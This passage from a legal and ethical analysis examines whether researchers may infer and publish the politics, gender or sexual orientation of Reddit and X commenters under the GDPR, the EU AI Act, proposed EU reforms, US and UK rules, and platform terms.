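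Removing a sensitive column from a dataset may not be enough. Van Bael & Bellis's *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* advises organizations to check whether their systems still use proxies for the deleted attribute. A list of subreddits is such a proxy for politics.

Some consider this reading of the law too broad. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) argues that it diverts limited compliance resources from the risks that matter most to people. That complaint is reasonable for a shop whose sales records happen to suggest a customer's religion, but not for a team that sets out to label people's sexual orientation.

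### What "manifestly made public" covers

Article 9 of the GDPR has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The argument that self-declarations are "consented data" resembles this exception, which seems to fit Reddit posts. But in C-252/21 the Court of Justice required that the person intended, explicitly and through a clear affirmative action, to make the information accessible to the general public.

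A commenter who writes "I'm a democrat" in an open subreddit has a fair chance of meeting that standard, but someone a program labels a Democrat does not. The exception might therefore cover the declarations researchers use to train a predictor, but not its predictions.

One public statement also does not bring the rest of a person's history under the exception. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, and the Court held in 2024 that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation for personalized advertising (C-446/21). The exception lifts only the Article 9 prohibition, so the team would still need a legal basis under Article 6 and would still have to inform people about the project.

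### The research exception

The team's best option is the exception for scientific research in Article 9(2)(j). It applies only where an EU or national law permits the processing and protects the people concerned, so the same project can be lawful in one member state and not in another.

Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, for example, lets researchers process special categories of personal data without consent if this is necessary for the research and their interests substantially outweigh those of the people in the data. They can publish personal data only with consent, or when publication is indispensable for presenting findings about contemporary events. A German team might therefore be able to justify imputing people's politics for its own analysis, but it could hardly justify releasing 13,000 labeled histories.

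Article 89 also requires researchers to use data that don't identify anyone if such data would serve their purpose equally well. Some of the statistical choices in earlier sections therefore have legal consequences. For example, a team that only wants to estimate the share of commenters who are women can delete its individual scores afterwards, and would struggle to justify keeping them. Researchers must also assess the risks in writing before they process special categories of data on a large scale.

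### Informing people whose data came from elsewhere

When an organization holds personal data that it did not collect from the person concerned, Article 14 of the GDPR requires it to tell that person who it is, what data it holds, where the data came from, why it wants them and who will receive them, normally within a month. In 2024 the EU Court of Justice held (C-169/23) that this includes data the organization generates itself. Article 14 therefore applies to the imputed labels as well as the downloaded comments.

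Researchers are exempt from informing people if doing so would be impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the research. They must then protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information they would have given them. Whether the exemption applies here is debatable. The team has no email addresses, but a program that can read 13,000 users' histories could probably also message them through Reddit. But Reddit might treat the messages as spam, and many of the accounts are probably inactive.

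If the team relies on the exemption, a notice on a university web page that commenters are unlikely to visit seems a poor substitute for telling them directly. A post on the forum itself, with the moderators' permission, would reach many more of them. Notice would also let commenters use their GDPR right to have wrong labels corrected.

Pseudonymizing the data before sharing them wouldn't remove the team's duty to inform. In the Deloitte case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that this duty depends on whether the organization that collected the data could identify people at the time of collection, not on whether a later recipient could.

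### What the Digital Omnibus would change

These rules may change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission published a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The package's most disputed proposal was to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information might not be personal data for one organization even if another could identify the person.

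The EU's data protection regulators, EDPB and EDPS (2026), urged lawmakers to reject the new definition because it went beyond the Court's case law. But according to Cuatrecasas's *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, they welcomed a common definition of scientific research and a limited new exemption from the duty to inform. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected to the research changes as well, and warned that companies could use them to justify commercial AI development.

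The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), shows that the package would do little to help the Reddit team.

| Proposed change in the June draft | Effect on the team |
|---|---|
| A definition of scientific research that requires independence, a systematic method and ethical standards | The team would probably qualify, if it follows its field's ethical standards |
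| Reuse of data for research counts as compatible with the original purpose | Small, because the GDPR already has a similar rule |
| Researchers who reuse data they collected from people directly may not have to inform them | None, because the comments came from Reddit and Article 14 applies |
| AI developers may process sensitive data that end up in their datasets incidentally | None, because the team creates sensitive labels on purpose |
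| Anyone who passes on pseudonymized data is processing personal data if the recipient might be able to identify people | Releasing the labels would be harder to defend |

The draft also suggests using consent to take part in research as a safeguard where necessary, and separates it from consent as a legal basis under the GDPR. The distinction is useful because a team whose legal basis isn't consent may still have an ethical reason to ask for it.

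EU member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and that negotiations can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own. Two parliamentary committees had published a joint draft in June that largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards for individuals, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But in early December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its work because of divisions within its largest group. For now, the team has to follow the GDPR as it stands.

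### The EU AI Act

The AI Act bans some systems that infer sensitive attributes, but only those that use biometric data. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) has prohibited systems that categorize individuals based on their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data, such as facial images, are produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics.

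The wording of a comment and a list of subreddits aren't biometric data, so the ban doesn't apply to the team's predictors. It could apply to a model that predicts ethnicity from profile photographs. Typing rhythm and cursor movements are less clear cases because they are behavioral characteristics, but the studies described earlier used them to infer only age and gender, which the ban doesn't cover. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

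The other relevant provision, Article 10(5) of the original Act, lets providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards and may not give other parties access to it. In a separate AI package, the Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and models. The Council of the EU expected to approve the package on 29 June 2026.

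Even an extended permission would cover only the part of the project that detects bias, such as checking whether a model predicts gay annotators' verdicts less accurately than other annotators'. It would not cover studying how gay annotators judge or building personas of them. Publishing the labels would also be hard to reconcile with the ban on access by other parties.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

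US research ethics rules would probably let the same project go ahead without review. The main federal regulation, the Common Rule, covers research that federal agencies fund or conduct, and many universities apply it more widely. It protects "human subjects", defined as living people with whom a researcher interacts, or about whom the researcher obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information. Review boards usually don't treat posts on an open forum as private. Even if they did, the rule exempts secondary research on publicly available information.

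A revision of the rule added the word "generates", so a review board could reasonably consider an inferred sexual orientation private even if the posts used to infer it are public. Few researchers will find out whether their board would, because a team that considers its data public may never ask.

The rule also creates more paperwork for a team that messages commenters to ask their gender than for one that guesses it without telling them, even though asking is more respectful. Messaging is an interaction, so it makes the commenters human subjects, which guessing usually doesn't do.

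California regulates inferences more strictly. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, an inference is personal information if a business draws it from personal data to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behavior or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see such inferences even if the business drew them from public information, because the inference itself isn't public. However, the law covers only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so it would apply to a large AI company that profiled Reddit users but not to a university. Its list of sensitive information includes sexual orientation but not political opinions.

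The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's structure when it left the EU, with some differences. UK law directly provides the research exception for research in the public interest. The exception does not cover research that is likely to cause substantial damage or distress, or research that supports decisions about particular people unless it is approved medical research. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made clear that commercial research can count as scientific.

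EU judgments from after 2020, including C-184/20 and C-252/21, don't bind UK courts. Under the UK regulator's guidance, the treatment of an inference depends on how certain it is and whether the organization draws it deliberately. A vague hint in someone's shopping history might not be covered because it is too uncertain, but the Reddit team's inferences probably would be because they were deliberate.

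### Platform terms

Platforms can contractually forbid inferences that the law allows. X's developer policy prohibits users of its data from deriving or storing inferences about a person's health, political affiliation, racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, sexual orientation or trade union membership, among other attributes. It doesn't list age or gender. The policy permits aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, so a researcher could estimate what share of a group of users are Republicans but could not keep a record of which ones are.

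Reddit requires researchers to get permission before they collect data through its official interface. Its Public Content Policy, published in 2024, bars companies that license its content from using it to identify individuals or their personal information. A team that plans to infer users' demographics should say so in its application for access, because approval to study verdicts may not cover labeling the people who gave them.

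The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. A study of how strangers judge a secretive millionaire would probably not qualify. Researchers who do qualify must still comply with the GDPR.

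Crowd-work platforms try to keep workers anonymous to those who hire them. Amazon bars tasks on Mechanical Turk that collect personally identifying information, and Prolific forbids researchers from trying to identify participants. Using a worker's ID to find their shopping profile or an account on another site goes against the purpose of both rules. Researchers seldom need to do this, since Prolific can supply participants' own answers to questions about age, sex and politics.

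### Unlawful, in breach of contract, or unreviewed

The table applies these rules to each step of the project. It uses X as the example platform because X has the more specific terms on inference.

| Step | EU data protection law | X's terms | US ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download public histories | Lawful with a legal basis, safeguards and notice or a valid exemption | Breach if the team scrapes without permission | Usually none |
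| Impute gender | The same, plus an Article 9 exception if the data also reveal sexual orientation | Not on the list of banned inferences | Usually none |
| Impute politics or sexual orientation | Unlawful without an Article 9 exception, most likely national research law | Breach | Usually none, though a board could object |
| Publish labels with histories | Very hard to justify without consent | Breach for politics and sexual orientation | Usually none |
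| Publish group totals only | Outside the GDPR if nobody is identifiable | Allowed if the team stores no personal data | Usually none |

Collecting data from a platform can be lawful and still breach its user agreement. The US data company hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 an appeals court found that this probably didn't violate federal computer-crime law. Later that year a trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. If a research team does the same, the platform can close the team's accounts or sue, but it can't make the research illegal.

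Violating Article 9 is more serious. Regulators can order a team to stop processing the data and delete it, and the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of an organization's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its regulators can fine public bodies, so a public university may face no fine.
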